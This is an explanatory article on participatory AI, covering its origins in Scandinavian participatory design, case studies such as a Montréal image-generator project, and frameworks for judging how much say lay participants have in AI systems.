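# Participatory AI: how lay people are involved in designing AI systems

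## What participatory AI is and where it came from

Participatory AI is work in which affected or lay people can influence decisions about an AI system's purpose, data, model, deployment or oversight. "Lay" here means only that a person has no specialist training in AI, so a nurse or a typesetter counts as lay. The field took shape around 2020, but many of its ideas come from participatory design, which Scandinavian researchers and trade unions began in the 1970s so that workers could help design the computer systems being introduced in their workplaces.

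*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example, a two-year project in Montréal with 30 community organisations, among them a Congolese community centre and a neighbourhood women's centre. The project worked on an image generator, a program that turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. The aim was for it to draw streets and parks that local people would find inclusive. In six workshops, 28 residents described their reactions to photographs of existing public spaces, which gave the team 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Residents and researchers merged and ranked these until six criteria remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Small groups of residents, each with an architect and a computer scientist, wrote 440 prompts. Eighteen participants then compared generated pictures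 two at a time, moving a slider towards the one that did better on a given criterion. The team showed three criteria at once because pilot participants had found six too tiring. The team used the 35,510 comparisons left after data cleaning to adjust the generator.

The adjustment partly worked. Comparing pictures from the adjusted and original generators, participants preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference about 1,100 times, or about half the time. (The 2025 paper gives a total of 2,200 judgements, but Mushkani (2026), a doctoral thesis titled *The urban right to AI*, gives 2,100, which matches the sum of the three counts.) The new pictures had clearer walkways and seating, but the ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs that residents had asked for appeared only occasionally. Two people who joined after the workshops showed no clear preference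 for either version. This might mean that the others preferred the adjusted pictures partly because they recognised their own work, though two people are too few to tell.

### Models, data and the AI lifecycle

The generator in that project is a trained model, so nobody wrote rules for drawing a bench. A trained model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Training repeatedly adjusts these settings until the program's output fits a set of examples, called the training data. Often people have to label the examples first ("this photograph contains a dog", "this post is abusive"), and whoever chooses the labels influences what the model learns.

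Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The Montréal team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator, on the residents' comparisons of pairs of pictures. Their method needed one winner for each pair, but a resident might think the left picture safer and the right one more inclusive. The team therefore chose the winner by majority vote across the criteria, leaving out neutral answers.

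A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as Stable Diffusion XL, on which many specific applications are built. Training the largest ones can cost more than a billion dollars. In *Participatory AI* (2025), Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, most of them at Aarhus University in Denmark, concede that no community-based process can realistically overcome barriers of that size, and they concentrate on systems that developers adapt from foundation models for a particular group or purpose. The same limit applied in Montréal, where residents influenced the fine-tuning but had no say in the pictures used to train the original model.

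People outside the development team can take part at any stage of an AI system's lifecycle: problem formulation (what the system is for, and whether anyone should build it), data collection, model development and training, evaluation, deployment, and oversight. *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton's 2025 review of 95 projects, gives examples from nearly every stage. Indigenous participants supplied stories and counter-stories to help define what an AI project should address. Speakers of African languages gathered text for translation systems. In WeBuildAI, a project with a charity that delivers donated food to people who need it, stakeholders scored the factors that the matching algorithm should weigh, then looked at visualisations of candidate models and picked the one closest to their own beliefs. Clinicians checked a sepsis-detection model against known cases,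 and the developers used their feedback to tune it. Wikipedia's volunteer communities worked with engineers to tailor automated moderation to their own standards. Magana Arango and Shilton found one clear gap. They could locate no organised participatory work on designing how people interact with large language models.

### Scandinavian participatory design

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved at its annual meeting to start a research project on the new technology its members would have to work with. The project, which ran from January 1971 to the first half of 1973, was meant to put the union in a position to bargain. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) says that no Norwegian union had run a major research project without the employers before. Kristen Nygaard, who worked on the project with union leaders and members, was already well known as co-developer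 of Simula, the first object-oriented programming language (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996, *Participatory Design*). *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) lists the project's results as technology agreements, textbooks and vocational courses, but no software.

Laws and collective agreements soon followed. In Norway, a 1975 agreement gave unions the right to appoint "data shop stewards", and a 1977 act gave workers the right to be informed about, trained in and involved in designing the systems used to plan their work. Sweden's codetermination law of the same year required employers to negotiate before making major changes in production, but let them decide if talks failed. Ehn, who took part in several of the projects, recalls in *Scandinavian Design* considerable disappointment among union members who had expected more.

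Bargaining was also limited because unions could only choose from what vendors sold. The UTOPIA project (1981–84) therefore set out to design alternative page make-up and image-processing tools for newspaper workers. Bødker and Ehn, in *Co-operative Design*, recall it as an attempt to "give the end users a voice". The researchers began with formal system descriptions, but these were too abstract for the graphic workers to do much with. A mock-up worked better, with paper boxes standing in for a mouse and a laser printer, and large drawings for screens. The workers used it to show how they did their job by acting it out.

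These projects shared three convictions. The first was mutual learning, the idea that designers have to learn how the work is done and users have to learn what the technology could do before either can say anything useful about a new system. Researchers in the Florence project (1984–87), which built prototypes with hospital nurses, treated this learning as a precondition for any discussion. The second was that workers' skill is a form of expertise, much of it tacit, so a computer should be a tool that the skilled worker controls. The third was that people have a democratic right to shape the tools they work with, whether or not their input improves the product.

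That political claim can be separated from the practical ones, and people have done so ever since. Bjerknes and Bratteteig cite a 1977 list of reasons for involving users. It includes better knowledge for the designers, realistic expectations and less resistance among staff, all of which an employer can want without giving up any power. It also includes workplace democracy, which does require giving up some power.

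By 1994 Bjerknes and Bratteteig had concluded that user participation had done little for democracy at work. In their account of the UTOPIA project, a vendor built a pilot system from the project's specification but ran short of capital and never brought a product to market. The project also represented only one craft. The women who typed journalists' copy into the system stood to lose their jobs to the same technology, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of their interests in the work agreements. The nurses' pilot system from the Florence project did better and stayed in use after the project formally ended.

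### How participation reached AI

American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products at lower cost. AI research mostly did not adopt it. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to AI's origins as a speculative academic and industrial pursuit, and says it changed when machine learning came to depend on data that large numbers of ordinary people produce and label. Failures in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring then led researchers, campaigners and regulators to ask more directly for public involvement. The paper describes a "participatory turn" in AI and an "emergent subfield".

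Participatory AI has other sources besides Scandinavian design. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, traces it to community-based research in education, social work and urban planning, which gives decisions to the people a project affects most directly, and to deliberative democracy, in which a random sample of the public discusses a question on everyone's behalf. People can use the term "participatory AI" to mean quite different activities.

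The field now has a conference, the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS, 2025). It opened online on 30 January 2025 and met in Paris on 8 February as an independent side event of the AI Action Summit. Young puts attendance at 250. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data listed a second meeting in New Delhi for 18 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit.

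Reviews of the field have been fairly critical. Magana Arango and Shilton searched Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish for material from 2017 to 2024, and stopped when new finds no longer added a region, a theory, a method or a form of participation. The most common methods were workshops or working groups (14%) and interviews (12%). They call the field nascent and fragmented, and judge that most projects borrow from participatory design "without significant innovation tailored to AI's unique challenges". Public records of the work can also disappear, as when Colombia's AI policy website went offline between their 2023 and 2024 searches, after a change of government. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) are enthusiastic about the approach but see only limited evidence that participatory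 design leads to responsible AI.

### What counts as participatory AI

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) compiled an atlas of participatory projects using a definition with two conditions that he could apply to hundreds of web pages. A project must develop, deploy or maintain a system that uses machine learning or related statistical inference to automate, support or structure decisions. It must also have a documented mechanism through which affected people, community representatives or frontline practitioners can influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, the conditions of deployment or the oversight.

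Whether a project meets this definition depends mostly on the word "influence". The definition also includes "documented" because a cataloguer can check only what somebody has written down. A community-run AI project with no public record would therefore not qualify, although few people would deny that it was participatory.

User testing doesn't normally count as participatory AI. If a vendor watches ten nurses try out a scheduling tool and notes where they get stuck, the vendor still decides what to do about those problems, if anything. The sepsis project is closer to being participatory because its developers tuned the model in response to clinicians' judgements. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the clinicians had an established way to influence the tuning or the developers just happened to listen, which can be hard to tell from a project report.

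Paid data labelling is a more interesting case because labellers do affect the model. More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped to filter and check the roughly 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a dataset that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems. Birhane and colleagues put "participation" in quotation marks when they describe this work. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) explains that small groups of researchers and engineers usually write the categories and instructions, which workers then apply alone, for low pay and with little control over the process. In Gao and colleagues' own project, journalists and activists annotated news reports of violence against women. They worked in several languages, discussed the annotation together, and could question whether AI should be used in that kind of reporting at all. Paid work can still be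 participatory. The Montréal team also paid its participants, some of whom made thousands of comparisons, but they applied criteria that residents had helped to write.

People whose social media posts end up in a training set are even further from being participants. They have affected the model without being asked, and Birhane and colleagues write that taking part "requires knowing that one is participating".

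An opinion poll about AI does not by itself commit anyone to anything. Young's example is a set of community forums that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which thousands of participants from around the world discussed questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. The forums went beyond a poll because participants deliberated, but they still produced polling results. Under Mushkani's definition, such an exercise counts as participatory AI if a documented path links the results to a decision about an actual system. He does not rule out consultation, and six projects in his atlas carry that label.

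A chatbot can also help to run a consultation, for example by summarising residents' comments on a new tram line. The residents may have real influence over the tram line, but this doesn't give them influence over the chatbot. Mushkani calls this "AI for participation" and doesn't count it as participatory AI unless the chatbot's design or governance was also open to participants.

### The atlas of 131 projects

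Mushkani's atlas holds 131 projects, with start years from 2006 to 2026. Of these, 124 began in 2018 or later and 96 in 2021 or later, which fits the usual dating of the field. North America has 38 and Europe 27, just under half between them. Africa has 16, Asia 11, Latin America 7 and Oceania 5, and the remaining 27 are global or span several regions. (The country labels do not quite match: the United States and Canada have 35 and 13, ten more than all of North America, presumably because some of those projects sit in the global or multi-region groups.)

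Mushkani sorts projects by type of participation: 39 are community-led, 26 are co-design, 22 are participatory governance (a say in rules or oversight), six are public consultation, six are participatory audit and three are co-governance. He also recorded the lifecycle stages at which people took part, counting a project more than once if it involved them at several stages.

| Lifecycle stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
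|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

People outside the development team mostly help decide what a system is for and whether it works as it should. They seldom take part while engineers are building the model. The Montréal project is unusual because residents' judgements went directly into the model's training.

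These figures don't show how common participatory AI is worldwide, and Mushkani warns against reading them as a census. He could include only projects with public documentation, and he searched mainly in English and German, so a European city that has to publish a register of its algorithms was easier to find than a village project discussed in Swahili on a messaging app. He concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work, so the figures cover little of what companies do in-house. Much of the coding also depends on judgement. He marks 70 records as core cases, 37 as cautious inclusions and 24 as candidates for further review.

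Some of the patterns in Mushkani's atlas are partly due to how he assembled it. The atlas includes the 95 projects from Magana Arango and Shilton's review, where North America and Europe also made up about half, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other on geography. Mushkani chose the additional cases partly to cover governance more widely, which must account for some of the 72 projects at that stage. The low numbers for training and development are harder to explain this way, although project websites may say less about technical work.

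The high number for problem formulation seems to conflict with an earlier finding. A 2023 review by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, as Elmqvist and colleagues summarise it, concluded that most participatory efforts come after developers have made the core architectural decisions. Differences between the samples may explain most of the discrepancy. Delgado's team read published research and interviewed AI practitioners, while Mushkani gathered civic and humanitarian projects, which are more likely to involve a community group from the start. But the 85 could also include projects whose developers invited people to discuss the problem and then built what they had already planned.

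## How much say participants have: the frameworks compared

Researchers have proposed several frameworks for grading participation, because the stages at which people took part do not show whether they changed anything. The frameworks measure different things, so a project can score high on one and low on another.

Suppose a city has a backlog of applications for emergency rent support. It signs a contract for a model that scores each application by how likely it is to contain an error. The city will pay low-scoring applicants at once, and caseworkers will check the rest. City staff then pick 30 benefit claimants and pay them to attend three evening workshops. The claimants rewrite the letter that tells people their application needs checking. They also review twelve pieces of information the model could use and object to two, the applicant's postcode and the number of earlier applications.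 The city drops the postcode, keeps the other and explains why. Nobody asks the claimants whether the city should use a model at all, and they have no role after launch, although the vendor retrains the model every year on new applications.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein published her eight-rung "ladder of citizen participation" in 1969, with American urban renewal programmes in mind. She called the bottom two rungs non-participation. On these, officials use meetings to win residents over (manipulation) or treat their anger as something to cure (therapy). She called the next three tokenism. Officials only tell residents things (informing), ask for their views but promise nothing (consultation), or let them advise but keep the right to decide (placation). The top three rungs are degrees of citizen power. Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions (partnership), residents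 have more say than officials or hold a veto (delegated power), or residents are in control (citizen control).

Arnstein's ladder ranks participation only by who decides. Arnstein thought that participation without any transfer of power was "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" (quoted by Birhane and colleagues), because officials could then claim to have considered every side. On this scale, the city's workshops are consultation, or placation if the dropped postcode counts as a sign of some influence, and Arnstein classed both as tokenism.

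Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied the ladder to recent research on participatory AI. They found that most of the work informed or consulted people, and little of it made them partners or delegated control to them. The papers were also often unclear about how much power participants had.

Even with a clear description, people can disagree about which rung a method belongs on. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, sorted the methods that people in the AI industry had mentioned to them and put surveys under non-participation, whereas Mushkani puts user surveys in the tokenistic middle. Groves and colleagues also put citizens' juries, small groups of residents who hear evidence and reach a verdict, under citizen power. But a company can ignore a jury's verdict as easily as a survey, so the rung depends on what the organisers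 have committed to do with the result, not on the method's name.

### Frameworks made for AI

Nesta's *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, a briefing paper from a British innovation foundation, has four levels:

- **Consultation:** people give their views outside the core development process, for example in a poll, with no guarantee that anything changes.
- **Contribution:** people do one of the tasks a model needs, such as collecting or labelling data, at a single stage.
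- **Collaboration:** people take part at several stages, or can question the model and shape its features (the pieces of information it uses to make predictions), even if somebody else set the problem.
- **Co-design:** people take part at many stages and also outside the development process, and every group discusses its needs and priorities for both the problem and the technology.

The paper adds five design questions for teams planning a project. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *Participatory AI Framework*, Nesta first used the framework in a year-long project with the Nepal and Cameroon Red Cross. The project produced two prototypes. One predicts which household items families in Nepal will need after a disaster, and the other lets volunteers in Cameroon check COVID-19 rumours by text message.

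Nesta's levels mostly measure how much of the work people take part in. The definition of co-design does not require the organisers to give up the final decision. The city's claimants helped to choose the features of the rent-support tool, so it counts as collaboration, the third of Nesta's four levels, although it counts as tokenism on the ladder.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) builds its framework from nine older traditions, including participatory design and deliberation theory. It asks four questions about a project: why it needs participation, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form participation takes. Each answer can fall anywhere along a range of four modes. Organisers *consult* people by asking for their preferences, *include* them by letting them discuss options drawn up by others, and *collaborate* by creating candidate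 designs with them. Participants *own* the process when they help to set its rules and decide its outcome.

This gives the city's tool a profile instead of a single grade. The letter counts as collaboration, because claimants wrote it. The work on the twelve features counts as inclusion, because the city had drawn up the list. The project is at the consulting end on who is involved, because staff picked the participants. Participants had no say in whether to use a model. A profile is harder to summarize than a rung on a ladder, but it is more useful to an official who wants to know where the city could have given participants more say.

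Birhane and colleagues sort participation by three purposes. The first is to improve an algorithm's performance, with people doing set tasks that make a dataset or model better. Their example is the Data Cards Playbook, a set of activities for documenting datasets. Its participants have fixed roles and little room to discuss how people will use the data. The second purpose is to improve the design process. People can influence how a product works, but the designers fix its boundaries and nobody asks whether it should exist. The city's tool fits this category. The third purpose is collective exploration, which starts from a community's own needs and allows the community to discard the project. Birhane and colleagues say this is rare in AI, where researchers prize efficiency and novelty and have to work quickly.

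*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of participation by the relationship between the two sides. Participation as work covers anyone whose labour keeps a system going, including people who don't notice they are doing it, such as drivers whose phones supply movement data for Google Maps' traffic predictions. Participation as consultation is short-term and episodic. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides, which Sloane and colleagues doubt companies can manage. In these terms, the 30 claimants took part in a consultation, and everyone who applies for rent support afterwards does unpaid work for the vendor, because their applications retrain the model.

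### Where the frameworks conflict

All five frameworks place the city's workshops below the top for related reasons: the claimants had no part in defining the problem and no lasting role. The frameworks agree less on other points than their shared vocabulary suggests. "Co-design" is the highest level in Nesta's scheme, but Birhane and colleagues list it under process improvement, where the designers keep control, and Groves and colleagues put it under tokenism. The frameworks also disagree about what counts as participation. Sloane and colleagues include labour that people perform without knowing it, but Birhane and colleagues do not.

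Suppose the city holds the same three workshops but then, before signing the contract, lets a claimants' association vote on whether to use the model and binds itself to the result.

| Framework | What it grades | Tool as planned | Tool with the binding vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnstein's ladder | Who decides | Consultation or placation | Delegated power |
| Nesta | How much of the work people join in | Collaboration | Collaboration |
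| Delgado and colleagues | Agency on four separate questions | Mixed, with use of the model off the table | Mixed, with use of the model on the table |
| Birhane and colleagues | The purpose of taking part | Process improvement | Partway to collective exploration |
| Sloane and colleagues | The relationship between the two sides | Consultation, plus unpaid work | Consultation, plus unpaid work |

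The vote is probably the largest single transfer of power the city could make, but it leaves two of the five rows unchanged. Conversely, if the city held a dozen workshops from problem formulation to launch, where everyone could discuss their needs but never vote, the tool would rise to co-design on Nesta's scale and remain in the tokenism category on Arnstein's. A claim that a project reached "the highest level" therefore means little without knowing which framework it refers to.

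### Whether a higher level is always better

Arnstein's ladder strongly implies that giving people more power is better. Delgado and colleagues say that their range of modes is not meant to imply this, and that not every project needs to aim to hand ownership to participants.

One reason is that participation takes time. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who said full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues fairly call this a straw man, but the burden is real. Another interviewee, who worked on a system for allocating resources, pointed out that nobody can vote on allocations a hundred times a day.

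Legitimacy is a harder problem. Birhane and colleagues argue that some decisions belong to democratic institutions, particularly where the law coerces people, and that participatory exercises run by private bodies cannot replace those institutions. Rent support is public money, and if 30 claimants picked by city staff could rewrite the eligibility rules, other residents and the claimants who weren't invited would have good grounds to object. A group can also be on a high rung while some of its members have little say. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site by a researcher who works with communities in Malawi and the Philippines, says that gender, age and ethnicity all affect how much influence people have. The post adds that community governance is slow and that its costs in Malawi exceed typical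 AI development budgets.

Power over a project also doesn't guarantee that participants get the benefit. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online as Masakhane, a community that builds translation tools for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles, from supplying sentences to building models, which puts the project close to the top of any ladder of participation. But Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more computing power could use the results to improve their own products and take most of the gain.

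In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Arnstein's aim but argue that researchers have said too little about the legal, economic and political arrangements that would shift power to participants. This criticism applies especially to the middle levels of participation, where participants' influence lasts only as long as the organisers' goodwill.

It seems more sensible to choose a level of participation for each decision than for a whole project. Claimants know better than anyone whether a letter makes sense, so they could reasonably write it. The case for giving them a binding say is strongest on whether the city should score them at all, because people who need rent support cannot go to another provider. But the elected council also has a claim to make that decision, and the frameworks do not resolve the conflict.

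### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues used their framework to code 80 research papers that reported participatory work on an AI system. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, for example how the system explained its output. Eight gave people a say in the model itself, such as its type, its features, its training objective, or the score at which the system flags a case. Eight involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose, but none of the 80 let them rule out AI.

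Yang and Delgado (2024) put the figure for that last point at 5%, which would be four projects, in a summary they wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the paper's own title, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. The paper is the better source, and it gives a reason for the zero: these were "AI projects" from the outset. That reason also weakens the finding, because the team included only papers that described the design of an AI system. The review would probably have missed any project in which participants talked the organisers out of using AI.

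The other counts don't have this problem. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Six projects found participants through established relationships with a community, and three kept community members involved from start to finish. Only 18 met the same people more than once.

Twelve of the researchers who wrote these papers gave interviews, and few seemed content with this. They blamed management targets, short grants and the pressure to publish. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," but thought that was still better than nothing.

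Corbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year, but both teams read recent AI research, so their samples may well overlap. Mushkani's atlas is a more independent check because it uses a different sample. Its 7% for model development is close to Delgado's 10%, but the two are far apart on problem formulation. Many of the papers in Delgado's sample concern assistive robots, classrooms or public services, and almost all predate the spread of general-purpose chatbots.

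### Commercial labs in 2022 and since

Academic papers contain little information about the companies that build the largest models. Groves and colleagues, at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, interviewed nine people from AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. ChatGPT came out halfway through this period, so the interviews are best read as describing the industry just before ChatGPT changed it.

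The interviewees liked the idea of public participation and could list many methods, but few had used them. The method they cited most was asking outsiders for feedback on a product, and the outsiders were generally subject experts. Participation cost money and nobody in particular was responsible for it. Publishing the results could look like giving away intellectual property. Managers did not always welcome the answers either. One interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. General-purpose models made everything harder, because people find it difficult to comment on a system with no particular use. (This is one source of what researchers call the participatory ceiling, the limit on how far any one community can shape a model meant for nearly everyone.)

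Groves and colleagues concluded that participants had no decision-making power and that labs made little use of participatory methods. They conducted only twelve interviews, and three interviewees refused to be quoted. But most interviewees had volunteered because they already knew about public participation, so their colleagues had presumably done even less of it.

Labs have since become more willing to consult the public. *Going public* (Groves, 2023), a longer report on the same subject, found that by December 2023 major companies were calling for more public participation and some were hiring staff to run it. OpenAI put out a call for "democratic inputs to AI", and Meta ran the community forums described earlier. The OECD post says that every major lab now conducts some form of public consultation, though it doesn't list them.

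There is much less sign that labs have given up any decisions. The online magazine Tech Policy Press describes a newer framework, Democracy Levels, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, which grades how far decision-making power has moved from a single authority to a democratic process. It puts a few early experiments by companies at the lower levels, where the public's conclusions inform a decision that the company makes alone. Labs probably consult far more people than they did in 2022 but keep about as much control.

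### The power to refuse

Some communities have successfully refused to share their data. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language for a project called Te Hiku NLP, enough to build speech recognition. Companies wanted the recordings, but the community declined to share them and drew up its own data protocols, because it believed outsiders with no connection to the language would otherwise shape its future. Birhane and colleagues treat this refusal as a form of participation. It worked because the community held data the companies needed. Benefit claimants are in a much weaker position, since the city already has their data.

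In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) looked at three American cases in which people had less bargaining power. They read 22 official, community and public-record documents and noted who spoke in them and what happened to objections.

The nearest parallel to the rent-support tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania. Since August 2016 it has scored families for risk when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county says community engagement was a priority throughout and counts six meetings about the project. The county's evaluation lists the outside parties as caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents list the families as participants. Other researchers, working with affected families, recorded the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and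 Saxena found no mention of that objection in the official papers, even as one the county had considered and rejected.

Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spoke at council hearings for years, but the council renewed the contract. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could deploy new surveillance technology. It also let them proceed without approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

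Oakland, California, went further by requiring its council to consider a recommendation from a Privacy Advisory Commission, and to find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, before approving surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena call this a partial escape. The commission has no veto, because the council doesn't have to follow its recommendation. The commission's nine volunteer members had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the members had asked for.

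Pandey and Saxena's explanation is that public bodies record participation in forms they can administer, such as attendance counts and coded comments, and a demand not to deploy a system fits none of them. They call this the "legibility trap". It suits Allegheny well but is less convincing for Detroit. The local radio report they cite for the council's vote quotes an opponent arguing in plain terms about the surveillance of Black residents, and a councillor saying that victims of crime want every available tool. He may have understood the objection and still voted the other way, in which case better records would not have changed his vote.

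### The charge of participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 that machine learning was heading for "participation-washing", which they had seen in international development, corporate "co-creation" sessions and urban planning. In some cities, for instance, developers must hold public workshops to get a permit, and can then ignore what people say in them. Written out in steps, the charge against a given project runs roughly like this:

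1. An organisation tells the public that people took part in designing its system.
2. Those people could not change the decisions that mattered most to them.
3. The organisation gains from the claim, for instance because customers or regulators trust it more.
4. Participants, or others whom the system affects, lose something, such as unpaid time or a better chance to oppose it.
5. So the organisation has misled the public, and people are worse off than if it had asked nobody.

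The best-supported premise is that participants have little influence, as both the 80-project review and Corbett and colleagues' paper suggest. People can still disagree about which decisions matter, since a clear letter about a late rent payment matters to the person who receives it.

Public claims about participation are often too vague to call false. Corbett and colleagues found papers that don't make clear how much power participants had, which is not exactly lying. Pandey and Saxena think people can be misled even when nobody acts in bad faith.

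Evidence on what organisations gain is mixed. One lab employee, worried about exploitation, gave Groves and colleagues a parody of the reasoning: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." The employee also said that five years of bad headlines had not affected share prices or revenue. If bad publicity does so little financial harm, a reputation for listening may not be worth much.

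Delgado and colleagues accept that some participation is worse than none, as when it extracts labour or crowds out a more serious process. Tawana Petty, who spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". But it is difficult to show that a workshop has displaced stronger opposition. In Detroit, opponents carried on and won an ordinance, though it contained a loophole.

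Defenders of limited consultation can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion, arguing that organisers should be honest about the limits. The city could write in its invitation that claimants can change the letter and the list of features, that the decision to use a model is already final, and that it will publish its response to every suggestion. Nobody would then have grounds to feel deceived. Delgado and colleagues similarly recommend that each project specify how much agency participants will have. The OECD post calls for governments and companies to say whether they sought feedback or shared power. Sloane and colleagues themselves accept short-term consultation if the organisers design it for the particular setting and reach the right people. Defenders can also point to Data & Society's *Democratizing AI*, a set of principles for public participation, which says that evidence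 from several fields links public input to concrete improvements in programmes, and sometimes to the rejection of proposals that communities did not support.

This reply answers the accusation of misleading people. It works less well for claimants who mainly object to being scored at all, because an honest invitation still leaves that question off the agenda. Some of them might reasonably decline to take part. The city also has to stay honest after the invitation. If its annual report describes the tool as "co-designed with claimants", the accusation applies again.

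## Who counts as the lay public

Even a project that gives its participants a binding vote can invite the wrong people. Organisers who say they consulted "the public" may mean a random sample of residents, the staff who will use the system, or a charity that speaks for the people the system could harm. These groups know different things and have different claims to be heard.

### Lay people, users and affected communities

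The lay public includes both people a given system affects and people it doesn't. In the city with the rent-support model, a retired teacher who owns her house is a layperson, although the model will never score her. A claimant is a layperson too, but she also belongs to an affected community because the model can delay her payment.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, call people "users" only if they use a system directly. A caseworker who checks flagged applications is a user in this sense. They call anyone who can be identified from personal data a "data subject". Many data subjects, such as people with an algorithmic credit score, never use the system directly.

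Caseworkers are also domain experts, as nurses are when a hospital buys a triage tool. They are highly trained, but in their own field. Sharvari Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, gives an example from Danish job centres. Data scientists there assumed the task was to build algorithms for profiling individuals, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. Developers need to hear such disagreements early. But caseworkers are not job seekers, and a project that consulted only caseworkers could easily miss what profiling is like for someone out of work.

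Organised representatives, such as the officers of a claimants' association, speak for other people. They often know how to negotiate, and members can replace them if the association holds elections. But they can overlook people outside their membership, much as the UTOPIA project worked with one craft and neglected the typists. Data workers, such as the ImageNet labellers, usually have no say in what a model is for. Bondre objects to companies that relabel data work as community engagement.

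Many people fit more than one of these descriptions. The last two rows of the table are harder to classify.

| Person | Trained in AI? | Affected? | Uses the system? | Speaks for others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | No | Yes | No | No |
| Caseworker | No | Through the job | Yes | No |
| Officer of a claimants' association | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Worker who labels old applications | Usually not | Usually not | No | No |
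| Programmer whom a bank's algorithm refused a loan | Depends on the job | Yes | No | No |
| Patient advocate who has learned statistics | Partly | Often | No | Yes |

The algorithm affected the programmer regardless of her job, but whether she is also lay depends on what she programs. She may know little about machine learning if she writes payroll software, but she clearly isn't lay if she builds credit models. If the project is about how the bank treats applicants, the organisers have reason to invite her in either case, and she might identify a fault that other applicants could only suspect. She doesn't represent those applicants well, though, because she probably earns more than most people the bank turns down. In a small group, the others may also defer to her.

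The patient advocate is a harder case. She may have taken up the cause after her own illness and taught herself enough statistics to argue about a diagnostic tool's false alarms. Machine learning relies heavily on statistics, so she would have some of the training that lay people lack. It would be odd to disqualify her for that. The Scandinavian projects wanted users to learn about the technology, and a strict rule against knowledge would disqualify members of a good citizens' assembly once they had learned enough about their subject. A more practical test is whether she helps to build or sell such systems. Whom she speaks for matters more. If she appointed herself, her views may have moved away from other patients' as she learned more, so the organisers should also hear from some of those patients.

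### Calculated and self-identified publics

*Participation versus scale* (Young and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction that cuts across these categories, between publics that an organisation can calculate and publics that identify themselves. A calculable public is a set of people that an organisation can pick out from its data, such as "users under 25" or "applicants with two late payments". These people may not know they have anything in common. A self-identified public forms when people notice a shared problem and organise around it, as opponents of facial recognition did in Detroit. Young and colleagues associate calculable publics with commercial AI, which operates on a very large scale, and self-identified publics with local, community-based projects.

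Both kinds leave people out. The city could list every claimant whose payment came late, but its records would not show the people who heard about the checks and never applied. Those people might find each other through a food bank or a tenants' group. But people can organise against a system only if they know it exists, and a claimant whose money arrives three weeks late may never learn that a model caused the delay.

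### Random samples or the most affected first

Researchers disagree about whom organisers should invite first. Some favour a random sample of the public, and Landemore, Sorota and Tang made this case for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In a lottery, everyone has roughly the same chance of a seat, and nobody needs connections or confidence to get one. At open meetings, by contrast, older, retired homeowners are often overrepresented and younger working families are often missing, according to Mackey Guenther, who used to collect residents' views on planning for a city in Washington State and is quoted in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). A random group that resembles the population also has a better claim to speak for it.

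The other side would start with the people whom a system is most likely to harm. Young argues that their closeness to the risks lets them propose specific changes that developers can act on. This argument is partly about knowledge. For example, a claimant knows that a late payment can lead to an eviction notice, while a homeowner would have to be told. The argument is also about justice, since the people who bear the harm should have some control over it. Young accepts that these people don't represent everyone, but expects the protections they win to benefit others too.

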